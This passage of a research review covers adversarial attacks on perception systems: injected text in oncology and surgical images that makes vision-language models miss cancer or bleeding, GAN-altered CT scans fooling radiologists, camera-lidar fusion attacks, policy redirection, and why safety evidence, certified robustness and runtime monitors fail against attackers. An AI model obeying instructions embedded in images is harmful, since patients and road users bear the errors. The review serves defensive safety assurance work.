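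Attacks on language models can have a wider range of goals. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* describes attacks, tested on 1,200 patient notes, that were meant to increase ibuprofen prescriptions and unnecessary scans and reduce COVID-19 vaccinations. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that manipulated models recommended ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease, for whom it was inappropriate, and names drug companies among those who might benefit from such attacks. These attacks were not perception-level, because they changed the model's instructions or training, but someone who could alter an image might have the same goals.

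### Instructions hidden in medical images

Writing on a medical scan can act as an instruction to a vision-language model, just as a sign in front of a drone's camera can. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested this with images from 18 patients with confirmed, easily visible cancers. The images included CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, skin photographs, views from inside the gut and stained tissue. The attacker wanted the model to report that the organ looked healthy.

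| Model | Cancer missed without an attack | Cancer missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The attacker did not need the models' parameters. These rates combine attacks that placed instructions in the image with attacks that typed them into the text prompt, so they do not measure the effect of altered images alone. When the writing in the image was faint, the attack still worked on GPT-4o and Reka Core but was weaker on both Claude models.

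Clusmann and colleagues also tried some defenses. Having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer did not help. Telling the model to behave ethically cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but had no significant effect on the other three models. Even without an attack, these general-purpose models missed between a sixth and two-fifths of obvious cancers, so hospitals already had good reason not to rely on them.

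All the images showed cancer, so the study could not test whether an attacker can make a model report disease that is absent. Zhang and colleagues tested for both missed and false findings, using surgical video. Their main experiment used 100 short clips and eight tasks, such as spotting a needle or a sponge left in the body. False text shown throughout the clip lowered the average accuracy of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 80% to 50%, and that of GPT-o4-mini-high from 65% to 24%. Text shown only briefly lowered accuracy less.

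For bleeding they used ten clips with bleeding and ten without, and labeled each with the opposite of the truth:

| Model | Bleeding present: correct before → after | No bleeding: correct before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% → 77% | 90% → 67% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% → 57% | 73% → 20% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 80% → 50% | 97% → 50% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 100% → 42% | 70% → 3% |

A model that was guessing would be right about half the time. GPT-o4-mini-high was right about that often under attack, so its results do not show that the attacker controlled its answers. Qwen 2.5-VL was right only 3% of the time, which guessing is very unlikely to produce, so its results do show attacker control. Gemini 2.5 Pro was least affected and sometimes warned that the text did not match the video.

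### Plausible mistakes on models the attacker has never seen

Readable text in a scan is at least visible to an observer. Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, studied slight changes to the parts of an image that carry no diagnostic information. They prepared the changes on publicly available models, then tested them on six other models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two medical models, using 1,000 images. In one example, the reported finding changed from a possible brain tumor to a normal brain. In another, it changed from a possibly harmless skin mark to malignant melanoma.

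The main results are scores from 0 to 1 that an AI judge assigned, not success rates. The judge gave credit when the diagnosis changed believably and deducted it for changes such as an X-ray becoming an MRI. The attack scored 0.79 on the open model InternVL, against 0.69 for the best earlier method, and just under 0.5 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The GPT-5 comparison is hard to trust because the paper's text gives the best earlier combined score as 0.225, while the table lists one of 0.300.

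A high score means that the model made a plausible mistake, but not always the one the attacker picked. In a separate test on 100 chest X-rays, any wrong answer counted as a success. The study is therefore better evidence that attackers can degrade a model's answers in ways that are hard to spot than that they can steer it to a specific wrong answer.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the changes are subtle enough to deceive human experts. They base this on ratings from three medical interns, who scored the quality of the altered images higher than that of images produced by two older attacks. Nobody asked the interns to pick out altered images from a mixed set.

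### Mistakes with no attacker

Unaltered images of some real patients mislead these models as an attack would. Mayer and colleagues collected 100 images of rare anatomy, such as a sixth finger or two kidneys fused into one, and matched them with 100 ordinary images. They asked 25 vision-language models simple questions about what the images showed. Average accuracy was 71% on the ordinary images and 28% on the rare ones. Three medical students scored 91% on the ordinary images and 83% on the rare ones.

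The models tended to mistake rare anatomy for typical anatomy. When shown a fused kidney, they answered that there were two kidneys 96% of the time. Larger models did no better on the rare images, and warning the models about unusual anatomy raised accuracy by at most 14 percentage points. When allowed to answer "unsure", leading models did so for only 2.5% of the rare images.

A confident, consistent error is therefore not proof of tampering. An investigator who finds a wrong report has to compare the image with the original from the scanner or check the same model's reports on similar patients. The students' results also show that people can often see what a model gets wrong if they look at the image.

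### Does a clinician catch the error?

Clusmann and colleagues recommend that people double-check critical decisions. How much this helps depends on what the attacker changed. If a perturbation or a line of faint text has misled only the model, the tumor is still visible in the scan and a radiologist can find it. But if the attacker has changed the anatomy in the scan, the radiologist is given the same false evidence as the software.

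Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested the second case in *CT-GAN*. They used a neural network to add or remove lung tumors in CT scans, and gave 80 complete scans to three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience. Thirty had added tumors, thirty had tumors removed and twenty were genuine. The radiologists did not know that anyone had tampered with the scans.

The radiologists made only one error in 60 readings of genuine scans, a missed cancer. But they reported cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added tumors, and found none in 81 of 90 readings of scans with tumors removed, though the paper's introduction gives the rate for removals as 94%. One radiologist noticed some noise near one removal, and nobody reported anything else odd. They judged that a third of the added tumors called for immediate surgery or a biopsy. A prize-winning cancer-detection program also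 classified all 30 added tumors as cancer, and found no cancer in 26 of the 30 scans with tumors removed.

Mirsky and colleagues then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. Additions still succeeded 70% of the time and removals 90%, according to the paper's detailed results, though its introduction gives 60% and 87%. The radiologists also suspected genuine scans. These rates are rough because there were only five scans of each type, but a warning alone clearly did not solve the problem. When the team tampered more crudely, by simply pasting in a tumor, one radiologist identified all ten altered scans but also called three of ten real ones fake.

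If an attacker adds a false tumor to a scan, it leads to more tests, which may expose it, though the patient has a frightening wait and perhaps an operation. If an attacker removes a real tumor from a scan, the patient may go home, and no one has a reason to look again. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that an attacker might want either outcome, for example to push a political candidate out of a race or to kill someone.

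None of these studies gave clinicians an intact scan together with a manipulated model's report, which is the situation hospitals using vision-language models would face. A rough calculation shows why it matters how often doctors read the scans themselves. Suppose an attack makes a model miss 89% of cancers, as happened with GPT-4o, and a doctor who reads the scan finds 90% of those. About 9% of all cancers would then go unnoticed if doctors read every scan, and about 73% if they read one in five. Both figures would be higher if a reassuring report made doctors look less carefully.

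Elnawawy and colleagues reviewed 20 approved devices and give further reasons why a person may miss a false result. Measurements vary so much between patients that an odd value may be normal for a particular patient. Some devices are used in emergencies, such as monitoring nerves during spinal surgery, when nobody has time for a second opinion. Others are used in patients' homes, where the only person checking has no medical training.

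## Why does ordinary safety evidence not cover an adversary?

Ordinary evidence for the safety of a learned controller can be strong. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Waymo's robotaxis had covered more than 220 million miles through March, with 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers had on the same routes. A manufacturer can use figures like these in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument that such a case leaves out a deliberate attacker has five premises:

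1. Test driving measures how often a system fails in the conditions it happens to meet, but an attacker chooses the conditions.
2. Safety calculations for backup sensors assume that the sensors fail independently, but an attacker can act on several at once.
3. An attack on perception breaks no part and breaches no computer, so it falls between the disciplines that deal with faults, poor performance and hacking.
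4. Evidence about attacks goes out of date when someone invents a new one.
5. Fail-safe mechanisms react to signs of malfunction, and a redirected system may show none.

### Ten million kilometers without a failure

Suppose a car fails with probability p on each kilometer, independently of all the others. It then completes n kilometers without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

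(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Ten million kilometers without a failure therefore support a failure rate of at most 3 × 10⁻⁷ per kilometer, or one failure in about 3.3 million kilometers. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock used the same reasoning to calculate how far autonomous cars must drive to show that they match the human fatality rate in the United States, which was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. They found that the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 mph.

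The bound applies only to driving like that in the sample. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explicitly assumes that the vehicle does not change and that conditions stay statistically the same. It treats a move to another country as a change that may alter the failure rate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) sets narrower limits. In its invented example, a safety monitor makes four errors in 50,000 decisions, and this figure applies only to city intersections with traffic signals, by day, in dry weather, within one range of speeds and with one version of the software.

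An attacker's arrival also changes the conditions. Write q for the share of kilometers on which someone attacks the car, p₀ for the failure rate without an attack and p₁ for the rate during one. The overall rate is

(1 − q)p₀ + qp₁.

If nobody attacked the car during the test, the clean record limits only p₀. If attacks later occur once per million kilometers and half of them make the car fail, they add 5 × 10⁻⁷ failures per kilometer, which is more than the upper bound from the test.

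If attacks had already been that common during the test, ten million kilometers would have included about ten of them and about five failures, so a clean record is evidence that attacks are rare, weak or both. This inference holds only as long as q stays the same, and q depends on what people decide to do. It can jump when someone publishes a method or a war breaks out.

A manufacturer could instead stage attacks during testing and estimate p₁ for the attacks it tried. A real attacker may try others, and a low error rate does not prove that errors are hard to find. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment on artificial data in which an adversary could reliably find mistakes in a model that was wrong on fewer than one in 100 million ordinary inputs. Nobody had shown such a tight relationship between error rate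 and vulnerability to an adversary for photographs.

Evidence other than road tests can help with p₀. Zhao and colleagues let an assessor start with partial confidence, for example 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some level, because engineers have verified a simple emergency-stop system that uses no machine learning. Their method then keeps the conclusion cautious by using the least favorable set of beliefs consistent with that confidence. To do the same for p₁, the assessor would need grounds for confidence that don't depend on which attack the adversary chooses.

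### Two sensors that fail together

Suppose a car's camera system misses an obstacle once in 1,000 encounters, and so does its lidar system. If the misses are independent, both systems miss the same obstacle once in a million encounters. Without that assumption, the calculation is

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(lidar misses when the camera has missed).

If the lidar system misses 10% of the obstacles that the camera system misses, the answer is one in 10,000, a hundred times worse.

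Engineers have known for decades that backups tend to fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on hard cases. The paper also describes a recent study of programs written by twelve AI models, in which combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent.

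*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) concludes from earlier experiments that adding a differently designed system cuts the chance of failure by a factor of 10 to 100 on average. In the camera and lidar example, that would mean a joint miss once in 10,000 to 100,000 encounters. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) found that designers cannot assume neural networks fail independently either, even when the networks use different data sources, though its results do not directly cover sensors as different as cameras and lidar.

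Careful engineers already allow for shared failures, but they estimate the overlap from past failures, by counting how often both systems missed the same obstacle. Those records don't show how often an attacker could make both fail. Suppose someone attacks in one encounter out of 10,000 and fools both systems half the time. The joint miss rate is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, 50 times the one-in-a-million figure, even if the systems fail independently the rest of the time. To keep the attacker's contribution below one in a million, attacks would have to be rarer than one in 500,000 encounters.

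Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, point out that sensor fusion protects a car only if nobody can attack all the sensors at once. They tested this assumption with physical objects meant to hide from a camera and a lidar together, and report that the attack also worked on other fusion methods. Khan and colleagues add that fusion makes the car depend on the software that reconciles conflicting sensor data, which an attacker can also target.

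This premise undermines the one-in-a-million figure, but it is no reason to leave out the second sensor, which can still make an attack harder. The route rules that kept simulated cars in their lanes worked because they used position data that the attacker did not control.

### Nothing broken and nobody hacked

Automotive engineers divide the work of preventing harm among three disciplines, and an altered road sign fits none of them neatly.

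| Discipline | Main standard | Usual concern | Difficulty with an altered sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional safety | ISO 26262 | Faults in hardware or software | The camera, computer and code all work as built |
| Safety of the intended functionality | ISO 21448 | Poor performance by a system with no fault | Someone created the difficult situation on purpose |
| Cybersecurity | ISO/SAE 21434 | Unauthorized access to computers and networks | The attacker needs no access to either |

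The strongest objection is based on ISO 21448, in the second row, which deals with systems that work as designed but cannot handle some situation. A network that misreads an altered sign has this kind of weakness, whoever altered the sign. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025), a survey of attacks on car perception, also relates adversarial inputs to this discipline. The logic of the standard allows a manufacturer to add altered signs to its list of dangerous situations.

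Deciding how much weight to give that entry is harder. ISO 26262 rates each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well someone could control it. Engineers can estimate the frequency of fog from weather records, but the frequency of altered signs depends on how many people want to alter them. Security specialists usually start from an attacker's skill, equipment and knowledge, which do not convert easily into a rate per kilometer.

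In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues report on an April 2024 seminar of researchers and industrial engineers. The participants agreed that ISO 26262, ISO 21434 and UN Regulation 155, which covers vehicle cybersecurity, gave no clear method for including security risks in a safety assessment. Companies had written their own inconsistent procedures, and their safety and security teams often worked separately.

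Bloomfield and colleagues showed that one team can analyze both accidental failures and attacks. They studied a self-driving golf cart with a Hazop, a standard hazard analysis in which a group considers what would happen if each flow of data were missing or wrong, and they included malicious acts among the possible causes. For a missing camera image, they listed hardware failure and tampering with the lens. Either could cause an unnecessary emergency stop, so they recommended automatic checks that the camera feed is live and the picture is good enough. They assumed an expert attacker, because anyone can buy and study the cars once they are sold to the public.

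That analysis used an existing method with a wider list of causes. The gap between the disciplines therefore comes from how companies and standards divide the work, and they can close it. A later section covers how far current rules have done so.

### Evidence that goes out of date

All safety evidence becomes somewhat less reliable as roads change and companies update their software. If neither the car nor its surroundings change, an old estimate of its ordinary failure rate remains useful. But the car's resistance to attack can still fall suddenly if someone finds a better attack.

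Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defenses that later researchers found weaker than first reported. Curran, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline*, describe a cycle in research on car sensors in which a new attack soon gets around each defense. They also find that researchers often test their defenses less thoroughly than their attacks.

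This history comes mostly from laboratories, and a new laboratory attack does not necessarily endanger cars on the road. Published attacks on traffic signs mostly failed against four commercial cars, as an earlier section described. A manufacturer could reasonably wait to withdraw any claim about its vehicles until it knows whether a new method works on them. But it has to check, because earlier test results cannot show whether the new method works.

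Retraining a network to fix a weakness also undermines the earlier safety evidence, because it produces a different network. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that sorted computer traffic into harmless and hostile sessions. Its accuracy on 170,603 test cases rose from 97.7% to 99%, but the retrained network got 784 cases wrong that the original had got right. These made up nearly half of its roughly 1,700 errors. They warn that something similar could happen in a car. If a camera network had been catching obstacles that the lidar missed, retraining could improve its average accuracy and still make it miss those obstacles.

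Strictly speaking, the n in 3/n resets to zero with each new version. Nobody can drive 275 million miles after every security update, so manufacturers have to argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Zhao and colleagues developed statistical methods for using earlier driving this way, but they require some justified belief about how the two versions' failure rates compare.

Troubitsyna and colleagues point out that security requires frequent updates, while safety engineers traditionally change a proven system as little as possible. A company faces this conflict as soon as it decides to respond to a published attack, even if no one has used the attack on a real vehicle.

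### When nothing looks wrong

The golf cart stops if it loses its camera image, but a clear image containing a misleading object would not make it stop. Similarly, a monitor that looks for malfunctions would not react to the redirected delivery van described earlier, because the van drives normally.

A good hazard analysis considers wrong values as well as missing ones. But engineers may dismiss a long series of errors in the same direction, because it would almost never happen by chance. Suppose a steering network makes a noticeable error to the left in one decision out of 100, and the errors are independent. The probability of ten in a row is 10⁻²⁰, which is low enough to ignore. But an attacker who controls the input can cause all ten. The analysis therefore has to start from every behavior the controller can produce, and rule out the harmful ones without relying on their being unlikely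 to happen by chance.

No team could list all the behaviors of a car or a general-purpose robot, but a team can set limits, such as a maximum speed, a minimum distance from people or a boundary that a drone may not cross. These limits work regardless of why the controller misbehaves, provided they use information the attacker cannot alter. They are most useful against physical dangers and much less useful when the harm depends on what an action means, as when a drone follows the wrong person at a safe distance or medical software gives a plausible but false diagnosis.

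This premise has the least evidence from cars of the five. Researchers have redirected game-playing agents, robot arms and camera drones, but attempts to steer simulated cars mostly failed while the cars' route rules were on. The premise is logically sound, since a monitor cannot catch what it does not check, but nobody knows how much it matters for cars in service.

There is more evidence for the opposite problem, a fail-safe that activates too easily. In laboratory tests, Bloomfield and colleagues found that a single false braking signal brought the golf cart to a complete halt before it could speed up again, which they note could be dangerous in the middle of a junction. They proposed braking only after several signals in a row. This would filter out random errors, but not a deception that an attacker can sustain for as long as they want.

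### Easier ways to cause trouble

Gilmer and colleagues doubted that anyone would bother with many of the attacks that researchers study. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so designers already have to build cars that can handle a missing sign.

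They made the same point about license plates and bank checks, where people can already cheat without fooling a neural network. They also looked for a real product that an attacker could harm only with a change no person could detect, and found no convincing example.

That is a powerful criticism of research on invisible changes, which Gilmer and colleagues mainly targeted, but it applies less to attacks that anyone can see, such as the patterned umbrella that drew drones closer. Removing a sign can make a car drive through an intersection, but it can't make a drone fly toward someone. They also accept that a less noticeable attack can last longer and be easier to deny.

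Even where a simpler attack works better, ordinary safety evidence does not cover it. A person who knocks over a stop sign can also choose the intersection where a missing sign is most dangerous, and test driving will include that case only by luck. The criticism is therefore best read as advice that manufacturers should prepare for crude attacks before subtle ones.

### An extreme case of unfamiliar conditions

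Another skeptical view is that adversarial inputs are just an extreme case of a familiar problem, since networks also make mistakes when nobody is trying to deceive them. In the golf cart tests, the team used a panel printed with the back of a car in place of a real vehicle. The network often labeled the panel a bed, probably because of the white space around the picture.

Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the adversary alters nothing and hopes that the model gets an ordinary input wrong. Every defense they surveyed was vulnerable to this attack, because every defended model still made some errors on ordinary inputs. Many of the defenses increased these errors, which made the attack easier. On this view, the best protection is to reduce errors of all kinds.

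Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed in a separate passage. He argued that the frequency of errors on ordinary inputs is the right measure when there is no attacker. Security also depends on whether errors are easy to find, whether an attacker can repeat them and whether different models share them. Errors can be too rare for random testing ever to find, yet follow such a regular pattern that an attacker finds one almost every time.

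Goodfellow proposed choosing a model according to how often attackers are likely to appear. Suppose a defense lowers accuracy by d percentage points on ordinary inputs and raises it by g points under attack. It improves average accuracy if the share of inputs under attack is greater than

d / (d + g).

For instance, a defense that lowers accuracy by 2 points on ordinary images and raises it by 26 points on attacked ones improves average accuracy only if more than 7.1% of images are attacked. The paper reports the same threshold for one real defense. No car is likely to face an attack in one of every 14 images, so average accuracy would almost never justify such a defense on the road. But an average counts every error equally. If errors under attack are more likely to kill someone, for example because the attacker picks the worst moment, the defense is worth having even when attacks are much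 rarer.

### The record outside the laboratory

People attack machine learning systems when they can profit from it. Gilmer and colleagues list spammers who design images to get past email filters, criminals who modify malicious programs to avoid detection, and pirates who alter videos to defeat copyright checks. These attackers can easily try again after a failure, and they profit as soon as one attempt works.

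Far fewer real attacks are recorded against the systems in this report. In the experiments on civilian cars, drones and medical software described above, the attackers were researchers, and as of 2019 Finlayson and colleagues knew of no real case in health care. In 2023, however, protesters in San Francisco immobilized driverless taxis with traffic cones. They deliberately manipulated what the cars sensed, but the method was about as crude as knocking over a sign, and it stopped the cars without steering them anywhere. The clearest attempts at deception are the painted trucks and tire-covered aircraft of the war in Ukraine.

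Waymo's safety record is somewhat reassuring. Its cars drove 220 million miles, exposed to whatever tampering took place on those streets, and still had far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Attacks therefore have not caused enough serious crashes to cancel that advantage. But the record covers only city streets that Waymo had mapped in advance, and injury figures would not show an attack that only delayed a car or sent it somewhere else.

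Investigators could also miss an attack that did cause a crash. Companies reported 617 crashes of automated vehicles to the US road safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024, according to Khan and colleagues. A false object that appeared for two seconds would leave nothing at the scene. Salako and Muhammad warn that operating records sometimes show that software failed, but not whether it missed a real danger or reacted to a false one. An investigator would need at least that detail and the original sensor data to recognize an attack. The lack of known cases is good evidence that destructive attacks on civilian vehicles have been rare, but weaker evidence that none have happened.

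### A difference in kind or in degree?

If attackers never changed their method or how often they attacked, they would differ from fog or low sun only in degree. Engineers could estimate q and p₁, put them into the formula and decide whether the risk was acceptable. Much of the skeptics' case is right for attackers like these, and better performance in unfamiliar conditions would help against both attacks and natural hazards.

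Unlike ordinary hazards, attackers respond to weakness. Fog doesn't become more common on the roads where a car handles it badly. But an attacker who learns that a car misreads a certain kind of object has a reason to use it again, and to look for something else after a repair. Past driving therefore cannot provide a stable failure rate for attacks. Spam filters have the same problem, so it is not limited to vehicles or neural networks.

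Ordinary safety evidence does not cover an adversary because an attacker can choose the conditions a system faces, the same attack can cause several failures at once, and the evidence can become outdated. A manufacturer therefore needs a separate claim about attacks in its assurance case. It has to specify what knowledge and access it assumes the attacker has, and which outcomes the system must prevent, including those where the system works competently toward the wrong goal. It also needs a rule for when a new attack or a software update requires fresh evidence.

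## Which defences give evidence that a safety argument can use?

An assurance case needs a checkable claim about attacks, for example that changing a camera image by less than a stated amount cannot make a car leave its lane. Some defences support such a claim with a proof, and others only with test results. All of them depend on assumptions about what the attacker can do, and several that once looked strong failed when a later attacker did something those assumptions excluded.

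### Training against an imagined attacker

In adversarial training, developers attack an agent while it is learning so that it learns to act well despite attacks. Researchers usually model this as a state-adversarial decision process, in which the agent chooses its action from a false state, but the effect of that action depends on the true state. At each step, the attacker picks the false state from a permitted set B(s), usually all states within a distance ε of the true state s.

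Let R(π, g) be the agent's expected return, as before, except that both the policy π and the attacker's rule g can now vary. Adversarial training aims for

max over π of [ min over g of R(π, g) ].

The inner part searches for the attack that does the most damage to the current policy, and the outer part changes the policy to do as well as possible against that attack. Neither search is complete in practice. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proves that an attacker can efficiently compute the best attack on a fixed policy, but that computing the best defence is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. The paper also gives efficient methods for many special cases.

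Adversarial training supports the limited claim that the policy kept a certain return against the attackers it has faced. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) notes that adversarial training of classifiers also typically gives empirical protection but no proof.

An agent can also allow for attacks when it chooses an action. Suppose a car measures an obstacle as 30 meters away, but the reading may be off by up to 10 meters. Under a pessimistic rule, the car considers every distance from 20 to 40 meters and picks the action with the best worst case, so it brakes as if the obstacle were 20 meters away. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) separated the effect of this rule from the effect of training. On two grid-navigation tasks and a pole-balancing task, most of the protection came from the rule. Agents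 that trained on attacked observations but acted without the rule did about as well under attack as agents with standard training.

The rule takes extra computation at every decision, and on one of the grids it made the agent too cautious when there was no attack. The agent also has to know ε, or an upper limit on it. The tasks were very small, so the result may not carry over to a car.

### A guarantee within a radius

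Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a proof. For a controller, the proof can guarantee that no input change within some radius alters the action in a single decision, or that the agent's return over a whole run stays above some level. *CROP* (2021) provides both kinds of guarantee.

Many of these proofs rely on smoothing, in which developers add random noise to each observation before the policy receives it. An attacker's change shifts the noise a little. If the noise is wide compared with the shift, the policy mostly receives values that it could easily have received anyway. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, use a formula for this overlap. With noise of standard deviation σ, an attack within ε can change the probability of any outcome by at most

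2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. In their pole-balancing test, σ was 0.2. The table combines that noise level with an invented agent that averages 90 points, on a scale from 0 to 100, when nobody attacks it.

| Attacker's budget ε | Largest change in any probability | Guaranteed average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 percentage points | 70 |
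| 0.2 | 38 percentage points | 52 |
| 0.4 | 68 percentage points | 22 |
| 0.8 | 95 percentage points | no guarantee |

The guarantee holds against every attack within the budget, including attacks not yet invented, which testing cannot offer. But the budget covers the whole run, so an attacker who spreads a budget of 0.2 evenly over 200 observations can change each one by only about 0.014, measured by straight-line distance. The derivation assumes that the attacker uses the whole budget on the first observation, a simplification that Li and colleagues take from earlier work.

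The guarantee also covers only the average score. An average of 70 out of 100 could mean that 30 of every 100 runs score zero and the rest are perfect. *CROP* therefore also offers bounds on percentiles, which limit how often bad runs occur. Developers estimate the unattacked score from simulated runs, so the guarantee has a confidence level (99% for Li and colleagues) and applies only if the real world behaves like the simulator.

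Li and colleagues found that training an agent to avoid risk usually raised its guaranteed score. In one task, the agent had to decide when to repair a machine that wears out. A cautious agent repairs early, so misreading the wear is less likely to change its decision. But an agent that was too cautious repaired so early that its guaranteed score fell again.

### Changes outside the limit

A guarantee that covers input changes up to size ε helps an assurance case only if something keeps the attacker's changes within ε. For random sensor noise, the manufacturer's measurements may provide that limit. An attacker who controls the data stream can make any change. Researchers impose a limit mainly because they expect people to notice large changes, but in a driverless car there may be nobody looking at the images.

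Printed objects usually far exceed the limit of 8 brightness steps, since a black mark on a white sign can change the pixels it covers by up to 255. Changing what the picture shows, for example by removing a pedestrian, also changes some pixels a great deal, even though the picture as a whole looks normal.

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that results within the limit can be misleading. Several recent defences had kept agents performing well even when ε was large. The paper concludes that the tests were too weak, because changes within the limit rarely affected anything that mattered to the decision. In its driving-simulator example, altering the image by up to 15 brightness steps made it visibly noisy but left every pedestrian in place.

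They then tried realistic false images whose meaning had changed. These defeated every defense they tested and cut the agents' rewards by more than half in various environments. Their attacker knew the policy and its defenses, controlled the image stream and could see the true state at every moment. Few people could attack a car this way. But the defenses had also looked strong against white-box attackers who stayed within ε.

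### What a bound on reward leaves open

Even inside the radius, a guaranteed return may not prevent redirection. Suppose the delivery van's makers have proved that at least 95 of every 100 trips will reach the depot under any attack within ε. An attacker who only wants the van to pass a certain warehouse can succeed while every trip still reaches the depot, so the guarantee does not rule out this attack.

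The guarantee does help when the attacker's outcome costs the agent reward. A trip that ends at the attacker's address is a failed delivery, so a guarantee of 95 deliveries allows at most 5 such trips, on average. In general, if the agent can earn at most M, has a guaranteed return of L, and loses c each time the attacker's outcome happens, the expected number of such outcomes is at most

(M − L) / c.

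With a guarantee of only 70 deliveries, the attacker could take 30. As c approaches zero, the limit disappears. Developers could add a penalty for each outcome they want to prevent, but only if they think of the outcome first.

Published certificates for whole runs mostly concern the agent's own reward. The stated aim of *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is a lower bound on the mean cumulative reward. The smoothing formula limits the change in the probability of any outcome, so certificates could also cover unsafe events. If a smoothed van never visits a certain address when nobody attacks it, then with ε at 0.1 and σ at 0.2 an attacker could send it there on at most 20% of trips. That guarantee would be weak, but it would concern an unsafe event rather than reward. A stronger guarantee, that the attacker cannot change any action, would prevent the attacker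 from redirecting the agent, but it would have to hold at every decision in the run.

### A defense aimed at redirection

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma (2024) tried to protect an agent without knowing the attacker's goal. They trained the agent to act almost the same way when its observations change slightly, because an attacker has to change the agent's actions whatever the goal is.

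They proved a limit on how much an attacker can gain from any goal. If an attack shifts the agent's choices by the same amount at every step, the limit simplifies to

attacker's gain ≤ √(2k) × the most the attacker could earn.

Here k is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the attack shifts the probabilities of the agent's actions. If k is 0.005, the attacker gains at most 10% of the maximum. If k is 0.5 or more, the formula does not limit the gain. The full version of the formula gives more weight to early steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a shift at step 100 counts about 37% as much as one at the start. Yamabe and colleagues therefore made the agent especially insensitive in the early steps and left it freer later, when it needs precision to finish the job.

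They tested this on simulated robot arms. As in some of the *RAT* tests, the attacks tried to make each arm do the opposite of its job. The table covers four of the ten tasks and gives the highest score that any of six attacks earned on the attacker's task. The second column gives the score of an arm trained for the attacker's task from the start.

| Attacker's task | Arm trained for it | No defense | Adversarial training | Equal smoothing at all steps | More smoothing early on |
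|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the window | 4,543 | 4,505 | 4,270 | 485 | 482 |
| Close the drawer | 4,868 | 4,760 | 4,858 | 4 | 4,860 |
| Open the faucet | 4,544 | 3,031 | 4,383 | 1,763 | 1,942 |
| Unlock the door | 4,690 | 3,421 | 3,277 | 787 | 691 |

Adversarial training barely helped, and on the faucet task the attacker did better against it than against no defense. The training had prepared the arms for attackers who wanted them to fail. Yamabe and colleagues call adversarial training "ineffective here" in slides for a 2026 conference.

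The new defense almost eliminated redirection on the window but had no effect on the drawer. Equal smoothing protected the drawer arm, but with no attack that arm scored only 2,156 on its own job, about half the 4,237 of the arm with the new defense. Across all ten tasks, the new defense improved performance on the arm's own job by an average of 28.2% compared with equal smoothing.

The proof does not turn these results into a guarantee, because nobody has shown that k stays small in every situation the arm might meet. Yamabe and colleagues say that the method lacks certified guarantees and may not be enough where reliability matters most. They describe it as the first defense designed for such attacks. An earlier defense, in *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), halved an attacker's success in driving an agent to a chosen goal,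 but that attacker altered the agent's actions, not its perception. That defense's results also depended heavily on the random numbers used in training.

### Alarms and what follows them

A runtime monitor watches for signs of trouble while the controller operates, without changing it. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) point out that most research concentrates on detecting problems, although a monitor must also respond to them suitably. They expect adversarial inputs to fool general-purpose monitors and recommend monitors designed specifically for such inputs.

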